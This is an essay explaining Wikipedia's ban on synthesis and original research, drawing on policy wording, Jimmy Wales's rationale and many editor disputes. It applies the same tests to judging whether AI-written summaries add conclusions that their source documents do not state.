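# Wikipedia's ban on synthesis and the detection of added conclusions in AI summaries

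## What Wikipedia forbids and why

Wikipedia's volunteer editors, many of whom use pseudonyms, may summarise what others have published but may not publish their own findings in the encyclopedia. Its no original research policy defines original research as any fact, allegation or idea for which no reliable published source exists. This includes what editors call synthesis, a new conclusion that an editor draws from facts that each have a proper source. (Evidence synthesis, the scientific practice of pooling the results of several studies, is a different thing.) If one reliable source states A and another states B, an editor may not write "A and B, therefore C" unless a reliable source has already published the same argument about the topic of the article. The ban applies even when A, B and C are all true and the editor has cited A and B correctly.

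People and machines can both make this mistake when they condense several documents into one text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now summarise news coverage, research papers and company files. Readers of these summaries have to work out whether a conclusion comes from the documents or only from the way the model combined them. Wikipedia's editors have argued over the same question since at least 2004.

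### The wording of the rule

The 25 April 2024 version of Wikipedia's no original research policy bars editors from combining several publications to "reach or imply a conclusion" that none of them states explicitly. Because the ban covers implied conclusions, an editor who never writes "therefore" can still break the rule by placing A beside B in a way that leads the reader to infer C.

The policy applies the same ban to separate parts of one source. Suppose a company's annual report mentions a new chief executive on page 3 and a fall in profits on page 40, but never connects them. An editor who writes that the new chief executive caused the fall has added a connection that is not in the report, and citing the report does not make the claim acceptable. A source can "directly support" a statement, in the policy's sense, only if it contains the information explicitly. Editors may rephrase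 the information, but they must keep its meaning and implications and may not take it out of context.

The published argument must also concern the topic of the article. The policy illustrates this with a real dispute between two authors, referred to as Smith and Jones. Smith accused Jones of plagiarism for copying references from another author's book, and Jones replied that scholars may properly use other people's books to find references. An editor can report that exchange from a source about the dispute. But the editor would break the policy by adding that Harvard's manual *Writing with Sources* recommends citing the source actually consulted but does not call it plagiarism to do otherwise. Even if this description of the manual is accurate, the paragraph now implies that Jones committed no plagiarism by Harvard's definition, which is the editor's own opinion. To keep it, the editor would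 need a reliable source that discusses Smith and Jones and makes the same point about the manual.

Strictly, a statement passes the test if a published source for it exists, even if the editor has not cited one. The statement that Paris is the capital of France needs no citation, because nobody doubts that sources for it exist. The source can be anywhere in the world and in any language. Taken literally, this would make synthesis almost impossible to prove, since no one can search everything ever published. Wikipedia's verifiability policy, in its text of 20 April 2024, avoids this problem by placing the burden of proof on the editor who adds or restores the material. If another editor suspects synthesis and challenges a sentence, the editor who wants to keep it must produce a source that directly supports it.

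### The United Nations example

The policy's best-known example is a sentence about the United Nations. It begins with the UN's stated objective, to maintain international peace and security, and continues, "but since its creation there have been 160 wars throughout the world". An editor could find a reliable source for each half, but together they imply that the UN has failed. If no reliable source has combined them in this way, the sentence is original research. The policy also gives a version that ends "and since its creation there have been only 160 wars", which implies that the UN has done rather well.

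Wikipedia's *No original research/sandbox* is an undated page where editors tried out changes, and it has no force as policy. It includes a remark, absent from the policy itself, that no conclusion "is explicitly drawn" in the first of these sentences but the combination implies one.

The words "but" and "only" imply the conclusions here. "But" presents the wars as contrary to what the objective would lead a reader to expect, and "only" implies a comparison with some larger number that the writer never gives. Neither word adds a checkable fact. Judging whether the UN failed or succeeded requires some idea of how many wars there would have been without it, which neither the objective nor the count provides. A historian may well have attempted that comparison, and an editor could then report the conclusion and attribute it to the historian.

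The two sentences are also a useful test of any checking method, because they state the same facts but imply opposite conclusions about the UN. A checker who verified only the UN's objective and the number of wars would pass both.

### Reasons for the rule

Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, wrote on its English-language mailing list on 3 December 2004 that the phrase "original research" came into use mainly as a practical way to deal with people who had their own theories of physics. *No original research (draft rewrite 5th December 2004 to 5th February 2005)*, a draft of Wikipedia's policy, reproduces the message. Wales argued that volunteers lack the means to decide whether a novel theory of physics is valid, but can check whether a reputable journal or publisher has printed it. They therefore leave the judgement of credibility to people better placed to make it.

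As a result, truth is not the test for inclusion. Under the verifiability policy, an editor who is sure that something is true must still wait for a reliable source to publish it. A note on that page records an older slogan, "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". The 2004 draft accepts that Wikipedia would have to turn away journalism worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, or science worthy of a Nobel, if someone tried to publish it there first. In September 2003, Wales had likewise said that a view held by only a tiny minority does not belong in Wikipedia, except perhaps in some ancillary article, "whether it's true or not, whether you can prove it, or not". The same rule applies to real discoveries and crank theories because volunteers have no dependable way of telling them apart.

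Another reason is that readers do not know who the editors are. The draft illustrates this with a story about an editor writing an article on the physicist Stephen Hawking's "Theory X", which has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. Over a beer, Hawking tells the editor that the theory is rubbish. The editor may not add the remark, although it comes from the best possible authority. Readers cannot all telephone for confirmation, and if they did they would have no particular reason to believe what they heard. The editor can instead take the story to a newspaper such as *The Times* of London, where a reporter and several editors would check it, perhaps with a lawyer, and Hawking and other academics could respond. If the newspaper printed the story, Wikipedia could cite it. Experts are welcome to contribute, but they too must cite their published work and may not draw on what they know privately.

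The Hawking story fits synthesis only in part, because it is about testimony, and readers can't check what somebody heard over a beer. When an editor combines A and B to conclude C, readers have both sources and could in principle judge the conclusion without trusting the editor. If the step is a sum, they can redo it, which is presumably why the policy allows routine calculations. The dangerous steps are those that take knowledge or judgement to assess, such as inferring a cause from a sequence of events. For these, Wales's argument about competence seems stronger than the argument about anonymity.

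Wales applied that argument to history in a message of 6 December 2004, which the draft also quotes. He wrote that an article can make "no new low-level claims" and still be original research if it combines known material in a non-standard way. He saw this most often in history, where some editors constructed novel narratives and cited primary sources for them (documents close to the events, such as diaries or census returns). Even if every citation were accurate, Wikipedia would be in a poor position to judge whether the resulting account was reasonable. He complained that people who fully understood why Wikipedia should not combine experimental results into a new theory of physics "may fail to see how the same thing applies to history". He attributed this partly to a lack of respect for history as a profession.

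The comparison is apt because it separates the quality of the data from the quality of the inference. A list of experimental results is not a theory, however accurate the list, and most people would expect other physicists to examine a theory drawn from it. A list of dated events is likewise not an explanation, but this is easier to miss because almost anyone can read a diary. The policy therefore lets editors use primary sources only for plain descriptions that any educated person could verify. For an interpretation, they need a secondary source, whose author has analysed the primary material.

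The ban on original research is one of Wikipedia's three core content policies, along with verifiability and neutral point of view. The neutrality policy requires articles to represent the significant published views fairly and in rough proportion to their prominence. Wikipedia's core content policies page, which is explanatory rather than a policy itself, traces the ban to the neutrality policy and to problems with fringe theories and undue weight, which fits Wales's recollection of the physics cranks. The three policies overlap, and the United Nations sentence violates more than one of them. Each half can have its own citation, so a quick verifiability check finds nothing wrong, but the ban on synthesis rules out the combination. The sentence also isn't neutral, because an editor who picks "but" or "only" judges the UN without attributing the judgment to anyone. The "What Wikipedia is not"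 policy states more directly that the encyclopedia is "not a place to publish your own thoughts and analyses".

### The same question in a machine's summary

Wales's worry about competence may not apply to a strong language model, which might reason from a set of documents better than its reader could. But the risk of misattribution remains. Someone who asks for a summary expects to learn what the documents contain, and will tend to credit any conclusion in it to their authors, who may have considered and rejected that conclusion or never had the evidence for it. A model can easily add such a conclusion when summarizing several documents, because to write connected prose it has to choose words that link facts from separate documents.

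Wikipedia editors can use anything a reliable publisher has published as a source, while a summary's only sources are the documents it summarises. If a newspaper has published C, a Wikipedia editor may cite the newspaper. In a summary of two other documents, C is still an added conclusion, meaning one that the summary states or implies but none of its sources states.

An invented case shows how such conclusions arise. Source 1 states that a plant had 12 safety inspectors in 2022 and 6 in 2024. Source 2 states that the same plant reported 10 accidents in 2022 and 15 in 2024. Source 1 contains nothing about accidents, and Source 2 nothing about inspectors. Here are four summaries of the pair:

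| Version | Text of the summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | The plant had 12 safety inspectors in 2022 and 6 in 2024. It reported 10 accidents in 2022 and 15 in 2024. |
| 2 | As the plant halved its inspectors, reported accidents rose by half. |
| 3 | The cuts in inspectors caused the rise in reported accidents. |
| 4 | Reported accidents per inspector tripled. |

Version 1 consists of fragments. A fragment is a single statement taken from a source and true to that source when read alone. No word in this version asserts or suggests a connection between the figures, though a suspicious reader might object that putting them next to each other hints at one.

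Judging the other versions requires the idea of entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A practical way to test this is to look for a situation in which the sources are right and the claim is wrong. Such situations are easy to think of for Version 3. The plant may have hired more workers, started a more dangerous process, or made minor injuries easier to report. Any of these could explain the rise without changing any of the four figures. The sources therefore do not entail, even together, that the cuts caused the rise.

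Version 2 is harder to classify because "as" is ambiguous. Source 1 entails that the plant halved its inspectors, and Source 2 entails that reported accidents rose by half. Each half of the sentence therefore has single-source support, meaning that one source alone is enough to establish it. If "as" means only "during the same period", the two sources together entail the whole sentence. But many readers will take it to mean "because", and for them the sentence carries an implied conclusion, something that wording, order or juxtaposition leads a reader to believe though the text does not assert it. Version 2 implies what Version 3 states, just as the United Nations sentence implies that the UN has failed. If challenged, the writer of Version 2 can always say that "as" meant only "during the same period".

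The arithmetic in Version 4 is correct. The plant reported 10/12, or about 0.83, accidents per inspector in 2022 and 15/6, or 2.5, in 2024, and 2.5 is exactly three times 10/12. Neither source establishes this alone, but the two together entail it, which is called joint support. The ratio is still an added conclusion because no source states it, and Wikipedia's ban depends on what somebody has published, even when the conclusion must be true. Wikipedia's allowance for routine calculations might permit Version 4, but only if editors agreed that the ratio reflected the sources in a meaningful way. They might not agree, because accidents per inspector sounds like a measure of how thinly the plant had stretched its safety staff, and neither source treats accidents as a workload that inspectors share.

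Researchers who check machine-written text also use the terms attribution and faithfulness. Attribution means that a reader can trace a statement to identified sources that support it. Faithfulness means that a summary contains only what its source text supports, whether or not that is true. If the plant had miscounted and the real number of accidents in 2024 was 14, a summary giving 15 would still be faithful, and one that silently corrected the figure would not. If an investigator later proved that the cuts in inspectors led to the accidents, Version 3 would be true but still unfaithful to Source 1 and Source 2. Citing both sources after it would not provide attribution either, because a reader would find the inspectors in one document and the accidents in the other, with no statement about a cause in either.

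## Telling a summary from a new claim

Nearly every Wikipedia article draws on several sources, so the ban on synthesis cannot be a ban on combining them. Wikipedia's *Combining sources*, a short essay that gives editors' advice and lacks the force of policy, accepts that one compound sentence may rest on more than one source even if no source contains the whole of it. An editor could write that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and died in France in 1934, with one source for the birth and another for the death. The difficulty is to tell this kind of sentence from a new claim. The policy doesn't arrange its tests as a sequence, but an editor can apply them in this order:

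1. Does a reliable source state the claim?
2. If not, is it a paraphrase that keeps a source's meaning?
3. If not, is it a routine calculation from figures in the sources?
4. If not, is it a plain compilation of sourced facts about the topic of the article?
5. Does the wording, or the order of the sentences, suggest anything further?
6. Has any reliable source drawn that conclusion about this topic?

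If the answer to any of the first four questions is yes, what the sentence states is acceptable, but the editor still has to check what its wording implies. If it implies nothing more, the sentence can stay. The last question is for implied conclusions and for claims for which all four answers were no. If a reliable source has drawn the conclusion, the editor can report it and cite that source. Otherwise the editor has to remove the conclusion or reword the passage to avoid stating or implying it.

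Wiki Education, an organisation that trains students to edit Wikipedia, uses an invented river as an example in its training module on Wikipedia's no original research policy. A government report from 2003 shows that Arghtron Industries paid a $6 million fine for dumping hazardous waste in the river, and an ecology journal reports that an endangered species of frog in the same river went extinct in 2003. If a student wrote that the pollution contributed to the extinction, they would be adding a third claim, not paraphrasing either source, doing arithmetic or compiling the two facts. Neither source rules out another cause, such as disease, so the student would need a further source that confirms the link.

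### Paraphrase and condensation

Wikipedia's no original research policy recommends that editors summarise the best sources in their own words, and allows faithful translation. A summary of a long discussion should reflect the source's conclusions rather than a passing comment. Suppose a historian spends thirty pages on the causes of a war and concludes that bad harvests mattered little. If an editor writes only that the historian "examined bad harvests as a cause of the war", the statement is accurate but will mislead most readers about the book's argument.

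Editors also dispute whether single words add a claim. In January 2022, they argued about a film article on the no original research noticeboard, a page where editors ask others to judge disputed passages (*No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 47*, 2022). The article reported that the studio had delayed the film in the days after President Trump and right-wing media outlets criticised it for "its perceived bias". The cited BuzzFeed piece did not contain the word "bias". One editor thought the word was a perfectly reasonable paraphrase. Another had read the sources and found criticism of the film for glorifying and possibly inciting violence. A film can glorify violence without favouring any political side, so "bias" would be a fair paraphrase only if the critics had complained of something like it.

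### Calculations

The policy treats adding numbers, converting units and working out a person's age as almost always acceptable. Editors may show the working in a footnote if it is hard to follow. Another essay, Wikipedia's *Counting and sorting are not original research*, extends the allowance to counting, sorting and ranking. If the sources show that Mario Cuomo became governor of New York on 1 January 1983 and left office on 31 December 1994, an editor may write that he served for 12 years without a source that gives the total. An editor may also name the coach with the most wins from published results, though a coach missing from those results might have won more. The allowance does not cover counts that people could reasonably dispute, such as the number of grains of sand on a beach.

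Rounding is usually harmless. An editor who turns 1,004,872 visitors into "about a million" loses nothing that a general reader needs. But if 49.6% of voters supported a proposal that needed a majority, someone who reads "half the voters supported it" can't tell that it failed.

Calculating population density takes two figures, which may come from two sources. A town with 12,000 residents and an area of 8 square kilometres has 1,500 residents per square kilometre. The editor must check that both figures describe the town within the same boundaries and at roughly the same date. If the population covers the whole municipality and the area covers only the built-up centre, the density will be too high even though the division is correct.

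A calculation can be easy without being routine. Wikipedia editors disagreed over an article that gave the median, or middle value, of several services' estimates of how many people used each computer operating system. One participant argued, in Wikipedia's *Talk:Usage share of operating systems/Archive 4* (2011), that "routine" refers mainly to the reason for doing a calculation. Working out miles per gallon requires division, but it is an obvious thing to calculate and people do it all the time. Nobody in the sources had thought of taking a median across these particular services.

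The policy now states explicitly that editors should not compare statistics from sources that use different methodologies, and the same median illustrates the problem. According to the editor who objected to it, some of the services counted unique visitors, others counted page hits, and one was heavily weighted towards German-language sites. When two such figures differ, the difference may come from the method of counting, and an editor who compares them without a source implicitly assumes that it doesn't.

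Other noticeboard discussions have produced rough rules. In one, editors had calculated that an unbuilt wind farm would produce 230 megawatts on average. A reply in *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 16* (2010) suggested that a calculation stops being routine as soon as another editor raises reasonable questions about its result, and that the article should then use a published figure. This seems right for the wind farm, whose output would depend on the weather as well as on its turbines. In April 2024, an editor asked about election totals calculated by adding votes from separate districts. Another editor replied in *No original research/Noticeboard* (2024) that adding many figures is tedious to verify but is still just addition, though the position might be different if the district figures came from different sources.

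### Compilations, names and conflicts between sources

A compilation is plain if every fact in it concerns the topic and the text relates the facts only by their shared subject and their dates. The sentence about Marie Curie is a plain compilation. Compiling often requires recognising that two sources use different names for the same thing. For example, if one source gives the population of Burma and another gives the area of Myanmar, an editor may put both figures in the same article. The editor doesn't need a third source to show that these are the same country, because nobody is likely to dispute it.

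The identification has to be that obvious, however. In another discussion from January 2022 on Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard, editors examined a sentence in an article about the "Cultural Marxism" conspiracy theory. It said that the scholar Matthew Feldman argued that the term derived from *Kulturbolschewismus* ("cultural Bolshevism"), an antisemitic term that the Nazis used. Feldman's passage reported only that some fascists had complained of "cultural Bolshevism" and that one British fascist writer had used the phrase "cultural Marxism". Editors considered replacing "derived from" with "is reminiscent of" or "uses synonymously", but each still credited Feldman with a view about how the terms were related. One participant said a reader could see the link with a little imagination, but Feldman had not stated it. Another pointed out that Feldman was writing about British fascists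 of the 1920s and 1930s, while the article was about a theory that arose in America in the 1990s. Even a perfect paraphrase would therefore have needed a source connecting it to that theory.

An editor may also report that sources contradict each other. If one newspaper put the size of a demonstration at 2,000 and another at 5,000, the article can give both numbers and name the newspapers. It should not add that the first reporter left early, or that the second newspaper sympathised with the marchers, unless a source offers that explanation. Anyone who reads both reports can see the contradiction, but without such a source the editor has no evidence of what caused it.

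An editor complained in the same month that an article on North American telephone area codes had gone wrong in this way. Several publications had claimed that the most populous areas got the codes that were quickest to dial. The article reported this claim and then argued against it. It pointed out that when the telephone company designed the codes in 1947, customers were not dialling long-distance calls, and operators entered them with tones, so the number of clicks made no difference. Its writer also discounted a telephone engineer's 1970 memo supporting the usual account, because it came more than twenty years later. These objections are sensible and may well be correct. The writer maintained that the article merely presented the facts so that people could decide for themselves. But the article used those facts to discredit a published explanation, and the complaint mentioned no source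 that had used them that way.

Editors may not publish their own reasoning in an article, but the policy does not apply to talk pages, where they discuss what the article should contain. An editor who distrusts a source can do as much research as they like there to decide whether to leave a claim out. In February 2022, an editor asked the noticeboard about a biography in which many sourced claims were almost certainly false, but the only evidence against them was one blog post. One respondent advised editors to remove such claims if they agreed, after a serious discussion, that every source had copied from a single bad one.

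### Describing a primary source

Editors may describe what a primary source plainly contains, so they can cite a record label's track listing for the songs on an album or a novel for its plot. *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 51* has a harder case, a sentence that cites the Roman philosopher Seneca to show that people linked mice with cheese "as early as the Roman period". An editor defended the sentence as only a description of Seneca's text. That is mostly right, since anyone with a translation can check whether Seneca mentions a mouse eating cheese. But some readers will take "as early as" to mean that Seneca's is the earliest known example, which his text alone cannot establish. "Seneca mentions a mouse eating cheese" would avoid the problem.

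Wikipedia's ban on synthesis also limits how far editors can interpret fiction. In January 2022, an editor objected to a fan-made map of Panem, the future North American country in Suzanne Collins's *Hunger Games* novels. Collins had not published a map and had written that the coastlines had changed, yet the fan's map kept today's coastlines. Another participant thought the case would be different if the novels had said which present-day states made up each region. Without that information, anyone drawing the borders had to interpret the text. Someone then found that the company behind the films had produced its own map, which would have given editors a published source.

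### What the wording suggests

A passage can pass every test so far and still lead readers to the editor's own conclusion. *WP:NOR*, DiCaglio and Mailhos's teaching materials for students who edit Wikipedia, gives an example from the article on fruitarianism, the practice of eating mainly fruit. It reported that the actor Ashton Kutcher went to hospital with pancreas trouble after following a fruitarian diet to prepare for the role of Steve Jobs, the head of Apple and a onetime fruitarian. The next sentence was "Jobs died of pancreatic cancer." DiCaglio and Mailhos argue that readers will conclude that the diet killed Jobs, which no source in the article supported. When a student raised this on the article's talk page, other editors denied that it was original research.

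One way to test such a passage is to ask why the last sentence is there. A biography of Jobs would give his cause of death anyway. In an article about a diet, his cause of death is relevant only if the diet had something to do with it, so readers will reasonably assume that the writer thinks it did. Checking the sentence against a source therefore can't show whether it suggests a new claim, because that depends on the article it appears in.

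Words about timing have a similar effect. The film article said the studio's delay came "in the days after" the criticism, and an experienced reader of film news would take the criticism as the reason for the delay. A participant in the noticeboard discussion warned that the timing was only an observation. Without a statement from the studio, the article had to avoid presenting the criticism as a definite reason for the delay.

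### The Smith and Jones example

In the policy's plagiarism example, the paragraph reporting Smith's accusation of copied references and Jones's reply is a plain compilation, because each sentence has a source about the dispute. The three sentences in the paragraph about the Harvard manual do not all fail for the same reason.

In the first sentence, the editor writes that Jones went against the manual's advice if the references were to works that Jones had never looked at. The manual states the general rule, but the editor has applied it to Jones and introduced a supposition about what Jones did. The other two sentences report that the manual does not call a breach of this rule plagiarism, and that it defines plagiarism as using a source's information, ideas, words or structure without citing them. A reader could check both sentences against the manual, and they would be a fair paraphrase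 in an article about it. But the manual never discussed the dispute between Smith and Jones, so in an article about that dispute they are off topic and serve only to suggest that Jones was innocent by Harvard's definition.

The conclusion also does not clearly follow. A list of references is arguably information, so if Jones took the list from another author's book without citing the book, a reader could use the same definition to find Jones guilty. Applying a general definition to a particular case takes judgement, and the policy leaves that judgement to someone who has published on the case.

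Editors sometimes combine sources with law to reach a new conclusion. In January 2022, an editor complained about a new section in an article on an Indian Catholic archdiocese. The section's writer had combined letters between Rome and the archbishop with passages of canon law, all of which may have been genuine, to reach their own conclusion that the archbishop was in schism with Rome. According to the complaint, none of the letters accused him of schism, and no reliable source had reported that anyone had declared one.

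### Failed citations and original research

DiCaglio and Mailhos ask how an editor can know that no reliable source contains a claim, when perhaps nobody has cited the right one. A citation fails when the cited source lacks the claim, though another published source may contain it. A claim is original research when no reliable published source contains it. Wikipedia objects to both, but its ban on original research covers only the second. An editor can repair a failed citation by finding a better source, but can't fix original research this way until somebody publishes the claim.

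The film article shows how easily people confuse a summary with a new claim. An editor complained that the phrase "perceived bias" was original research because BuzzFeed had not used it. Another editor then pointed to an article in IndieWire, a film publication, that described a "right-wing backlash over its perceived bias". If IndieWire counts as reliable, the phrase was never original research, and the film article only needed a different citation.

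Someone who checks an AI summary normally sees only the documents the model was given. They can tell whether a claim appears in those documents, but not whether it appears anywhere else. The check can therefore find the equivalent of a failed citation but cannot prove original research in Wikipedia's sense. For most purposes this hardly matters, because the reader of a summary wants to know what the documents contain. It does matter when a checker lets through a claim that is missing from the documents because they know it is well established. The checker has then applied Wikipedia's test, which is whether the claim exists somewhere, to a summary that was supposed to report only what particular documents contain.

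### The four plant summaries

These tests can sort the four invented summaries about the plant that cut its safety inspectors from 12 to 6 while reported accidents rose from 10 to 15. The result depends on whether the text is a Wikipedia article, which may use any reliable source, or a summary of only Source 1 and Source 2.

| Version | In a Wikipedia article | In a summary of the two sources |
|---|---|---|
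| 1. The four figures, side by side | Acceptable as a plain compilation, unless the setting suggests a cause | No added conclusion, with the same exception |
| 2. "As the plant halved its inspectors…" | Uncertain, because "as" may mean "because" | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| 3. The cuts caused the rise | Synthesis, unless a reliable source about this plant has drawn the conclusion | An added conclusion, whatever other sources contain |
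| 4. Accidents per inspector tripled | Uncertain, because editors may not accept the ratio as a routine calculation | An added conclusion, though the two sources jointly entail it |

Version 3 is the easiest to classify because it has the same form as the claim about the river and the frogs. An editor looking for a source to support it might find a study showing that factories with fewer inspectors generally have more accidents. That would not be enough for Wikipedia, because the study would not discuss this plant, just as the Harvard manual does not discuss Jones. The editor would need a source that had examined this plant and blamed the cuts.

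Version 1 is acceptable in a general description of the plant, where a reader would expect figures for both staff and accidents. The same two sentences would imply what Version 3 states if they appeared under the heading "Effects of the staff cuts".

In Version 2, "halved" and "rose by half" are routine calculations, and the only doubt is whether "as" implies that one change caused the other. Editors could disagree about how most readers would take that word, and no source can settle the matter, so it is easier to reword the sentence. "Between 2022 and 2024 the number of inspectors fell from 12 to 6, and reported accidents rose from 10 to 15" keeps all the information and suggests a causal link less strongly, though it still puts the two changes together.

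Version 4 resembles population density, which also divides a figure from one source by a figure from another. But density is a standard measure that readers already know, while accidents per inspector is one the writer chose. People who study workplace safety would more naturally compare accidents with the number of workers or hours worked, and neither source gives those numbers. If the workforce had doubled, accidents per worker would have fallen by a quarter while accidents per inspector tripled. An editor could reasonably question the ratio for this reason, and the calculation would then no longer count as routine under the noticeboard's rule of thumb.

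## Cases on which editors disagree

Editors who apply these tests in good faith still reach opposite answers, because they disagree about how much inference a summary may contain. On a strict reading of the ban, a source must state the conclusion. On a permissive reading, harmless inference is part of summarising, and the ban covers only new claims that somebody could reasonably doubt.

### The strict and permissive readings

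An editor in a January 2025 dispute, now in Wikipedia's *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 53*, stated the strict reading: "if it isn't explicitly stated, we shouldn't be using it". An editor in another dispute there wrote that Wikipedia has to summarise what sources are saying, "not just what they are implying". On this view, even a good inference isn't allowed. A participant in Wikipedia's *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 48* (2022) argued that the policy has no exception for synthesis done really well. That fits Jimmy Wales's reason for the rule, since volunteers who can't judge a new theory can't reliably pick out good synthesis either. The strict reading also makes checking easier, because the checker only has to find a statement, not assess an argument.

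Wikipedia's essay *What SYNTH is not* is the best-known defence of the permissive reading ("SYNTH" is editors' abbreviation for the ban on synthesis). It argues that editors should apply the ban with judgement, and that summarising sources or placing facts side by side is not in itself synthesis. It also argues that editors who object to a passage should be able to explain what new claim it makes and why the sources don't support that claim. In Wikipedia's *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 23*, an editor argued similarly that someone who writes "Examples include: A, B, C" draws no inference, because each item stands on its own and the writer could reorder the items or drop all but one.

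The strict reading, taken literally, would rule out some ordinary reading comprehension. In March 2024, editors on Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard discussed an Australian news article about the One Nation party. The article reported that One Nation had formed an alliance with "two other conservative minor parties", and said in the next paragraph that One Nation's MPs would work with the leader of the Shooters, Fishers and Farmers and an MP from the Liberal Democrats. No sentence called the Liberal Democrats conservative, but a reader who works out which two parties the reporter meant will conclude that they are. One editor considered this explicit. A stricter editor could still answer that a passing adjective in a story about an alliance is thin evidence of the party's ideology, which is what the Wikipedia article was meant to state.

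### How the wording changed

Earlier versions of Wikipedia's no original research policy banned combining published material to "advance a position" that the sources did not advance. The current policy bans combining it to "reach or imply a conclusion" that none of the sources states. For some years the policy contained both phrases, with the older one in the heading of the section on synthesis and the newer one in the text below it.

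The older phrase describes advocacy. It fits the United Nations sentence, whose writer seems to want readers to think badly of the UN, and the paragraph that defends Jones with the Harvard manual. But an editor who takes no side could fairly say that a passage advanced no position. Someone who calculates the average output of an unbuilt wind farm isn't campaigning for anything, but may still have published a figure that no source contains.

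"Reach a conclusion" covers that editor too, and "imply" covers the editor who leaves readers to draw the conclusion. The newer wording also makes the writer's motives irrelevant, so editors can settle a dispute from the text and its sources. This matters for machine summaries, where it may make little sense to ask what position the writer meant to advance. However, it also opens many more sentences to challenge, because almost any informative sentence leads a reader to conclude something.

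### Simple logic and differences in context

In 2014, editors discussed on a talk page whether simple logic counts as synthesis. The example was whether an editor may write that A is taller than C if one source states that A is taller than B and another that B is taller than C. The permissive reading allows this because the conclusion is easy to check and too trivial to publish as research. The reply was that the two sources may have measured height differently.

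That objection sounds pedantic until one tries it on buildings, which people measure either to the roof or to the tip of the antenna. Here are three invented towers:

| Tower | Height to roof | Height to tip |
|---|---|---|
| A | 290 m | 350 m |
| B | 310 m | 330 m |
| C | 300 m | 360 m |

If one source measures buildings to the tip and another measures to the roof, the first can correctly report that A is taller than B and the second that B is taller than C. An editor who combines them will write that A is taller than C, which is false on both measures. The inference would be valid if "taller" meant the same thing in both sources, but it doesn't, and the sources may not mention the difference.

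An editor who finds that both sources give heights measured to the roof can safely draw the conclusion, since Wikipedia allows routine sorting such as ranking published heights. The objection therefore shows only that editors must establish that the terms match before they use logic, which they can't do if the sources give only the word "taller".

Applying a general statement to a particular case can go wrong in the same way. In September 2022, editors on Wikipedia's no original research noticeboard argued about an article that described lavender oil as poisonous in amounts as small as 5 millilitres. One of them quoted a source saying that this amount of essential oil can cause life-threatening toxicity in children, "the risk depending on the oil used". The editor who objected to the claim had looked up the study behind the figure and found that it did not cover lavender. Another editor answered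 that the cited sources gave the figure for all the oils they discussed, including lavender, and that the objector was the one doing original research by second-guessing them. Editors shouldn't correct a source based on their own reading of its footnotes, but the Wikipedia sentence left out the source's own warning that the risk varied between oils, as well as its mention of children.

The January 2025 dispute involved a longer chain and concerned the Cass Review, an inquiry led by Hilary Cass into England's health services for children who question their gender. In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, published a report that criticised restrictions on puberty blockers, which delay puberty. One of its examples was a 2023 announcement by NHS England, which runs the health service there, that it would offer the drugs only to patients in a clinical trial. The report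 did not mention the Cass Review, but editors quoted it in the "criticism" section of the article about the review.

They reasoned, much as in the argument about height, that the health service had adopted a policy on the review's recommendation and the Council had criticised that policy, so the Council had criticised the recommendation. The editor who objected replied that the 2023 rules were provisional, that separate evidence reviews from 2020 had prompted them, and that Cass's final report did not appear until April 2024. A defender of the passage answered that Cass's interim report had already recommended the restriction.

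Even if the defenders were right about the dates, the conclusion wouldn't necessarily follow, because people can object to how a health service carried out a recommendation without objecting to the recommendation itself. By the objector's count, five editors thought the passage was acceptable and two thought it was original research. After several rounds of argument about the chain, the dispute eased when a defender pointed to a *New York Times* article. The defender said it attributed the later ban on puberty blockers to the review and reported that several members of parliament had objected to the ban on the grounds the Council had raised. The objector agreed that this source would have been enough from the start.

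### Connecting words

In March 2024, a Wikipedia editor went to the no original research noticeboard to defend a sentence they had written, which cited Seneca to link mice with cheese "as early as the Roman period". The editor argued that the association must have existed then because Seneca lived in the Roman period and his text mentions a mouse eating cheese, and compared this reasoning to 1+1=2.

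The first editor to reply thought the connecting clauses might suggest a first occurrence. The author offered to restore the original wording, "at least as early as", which they had shortened for style. That wording is more accurate because it allows for earlier examples. The editor preferred to drop the framing and just report what Seneca wrote, so the author drafted a version that began, "In the first century AD, Seneca mentioned that 'a mouse eats cheese'." The editor saw no original research in that version.

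Another participant went further and denied that Seneca had associated mice with cheese at all. The words come from a joke about bad logic in one of Seneca's letters: "mouse" is a syllable; a mouse eats cheese; therefore a syllable eats cheese. This participant argued that the mouse in the joke could equally have danced in the prairie, and added, "He said it and that's all we can say." The author thought this proved the opposite, because if any action would have served, Seneca must have picked eating cheese because it came to mind when he thought of mice. The participant replied, "I don't know and nor do you."

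The author's inference is plausible, and most people would probably accept it in conversation. But it is a claim about what was in Seneca's mind, and the sentence needed no such claim to be useful. (The joke is itself a small case of synthesis. Both premises are true, and the conclusion is absurd because "mouse" means a word in one of them and an animal in the other.)

The discussion ended without a formal decision. Several editors agreed that an article could report Seneca's words but disagreed about whether it should. Some wanted a secondary source to show that the remark mattered to the history of ideas about mice. The author found scholarly articles that discussed it, but they dealt with logic and humour, not with what mice eat. A checker looking only for unsupported claims would pass the reworded sentence without examining why it was included.

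### Choosing the weights

A dispute from August 2021 shows how a calculation that everyone agrees is correct can add a conclusion. Wikipedia's *No original research/Noticeboard/Archive 46* records an argument about a table of polls in which historians had ranked US presidents. Each poll's ranking was divided into four quartiles, with the best presidents in the first. The last column gave the quartile in which each president had appeared most often.

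The editor who complained about this column gave an example with two imaginary presidents and nine polls. The averages here follow from the editor's figures, and a lower average means a better ranking:

| | Polls in first quartile | Polls in second quartile | Polls in third quartile | Most frequent quartile | Average quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| President X | 0 | 5 | 4 | Second | 2.44 |
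| President Y | 2 | 3 | 4 | Third | 2.22 |

Historians rated Y more highly than X, yet Y got the worse label in the column. If the two polls that put Y in the first quartile had ranked Y lower, in the second, Y would have had five second-quartile results and a better label.

The complainant suggested using an average instead. The column's main defender answered that averaging the polls would be synthesis, while finding the most frequent result was only counting. The defender added that editors had agreed on the column for this reason after a long discussion. The complainant saw no difference, since both methods use simple arithmetic to turn many results into one.

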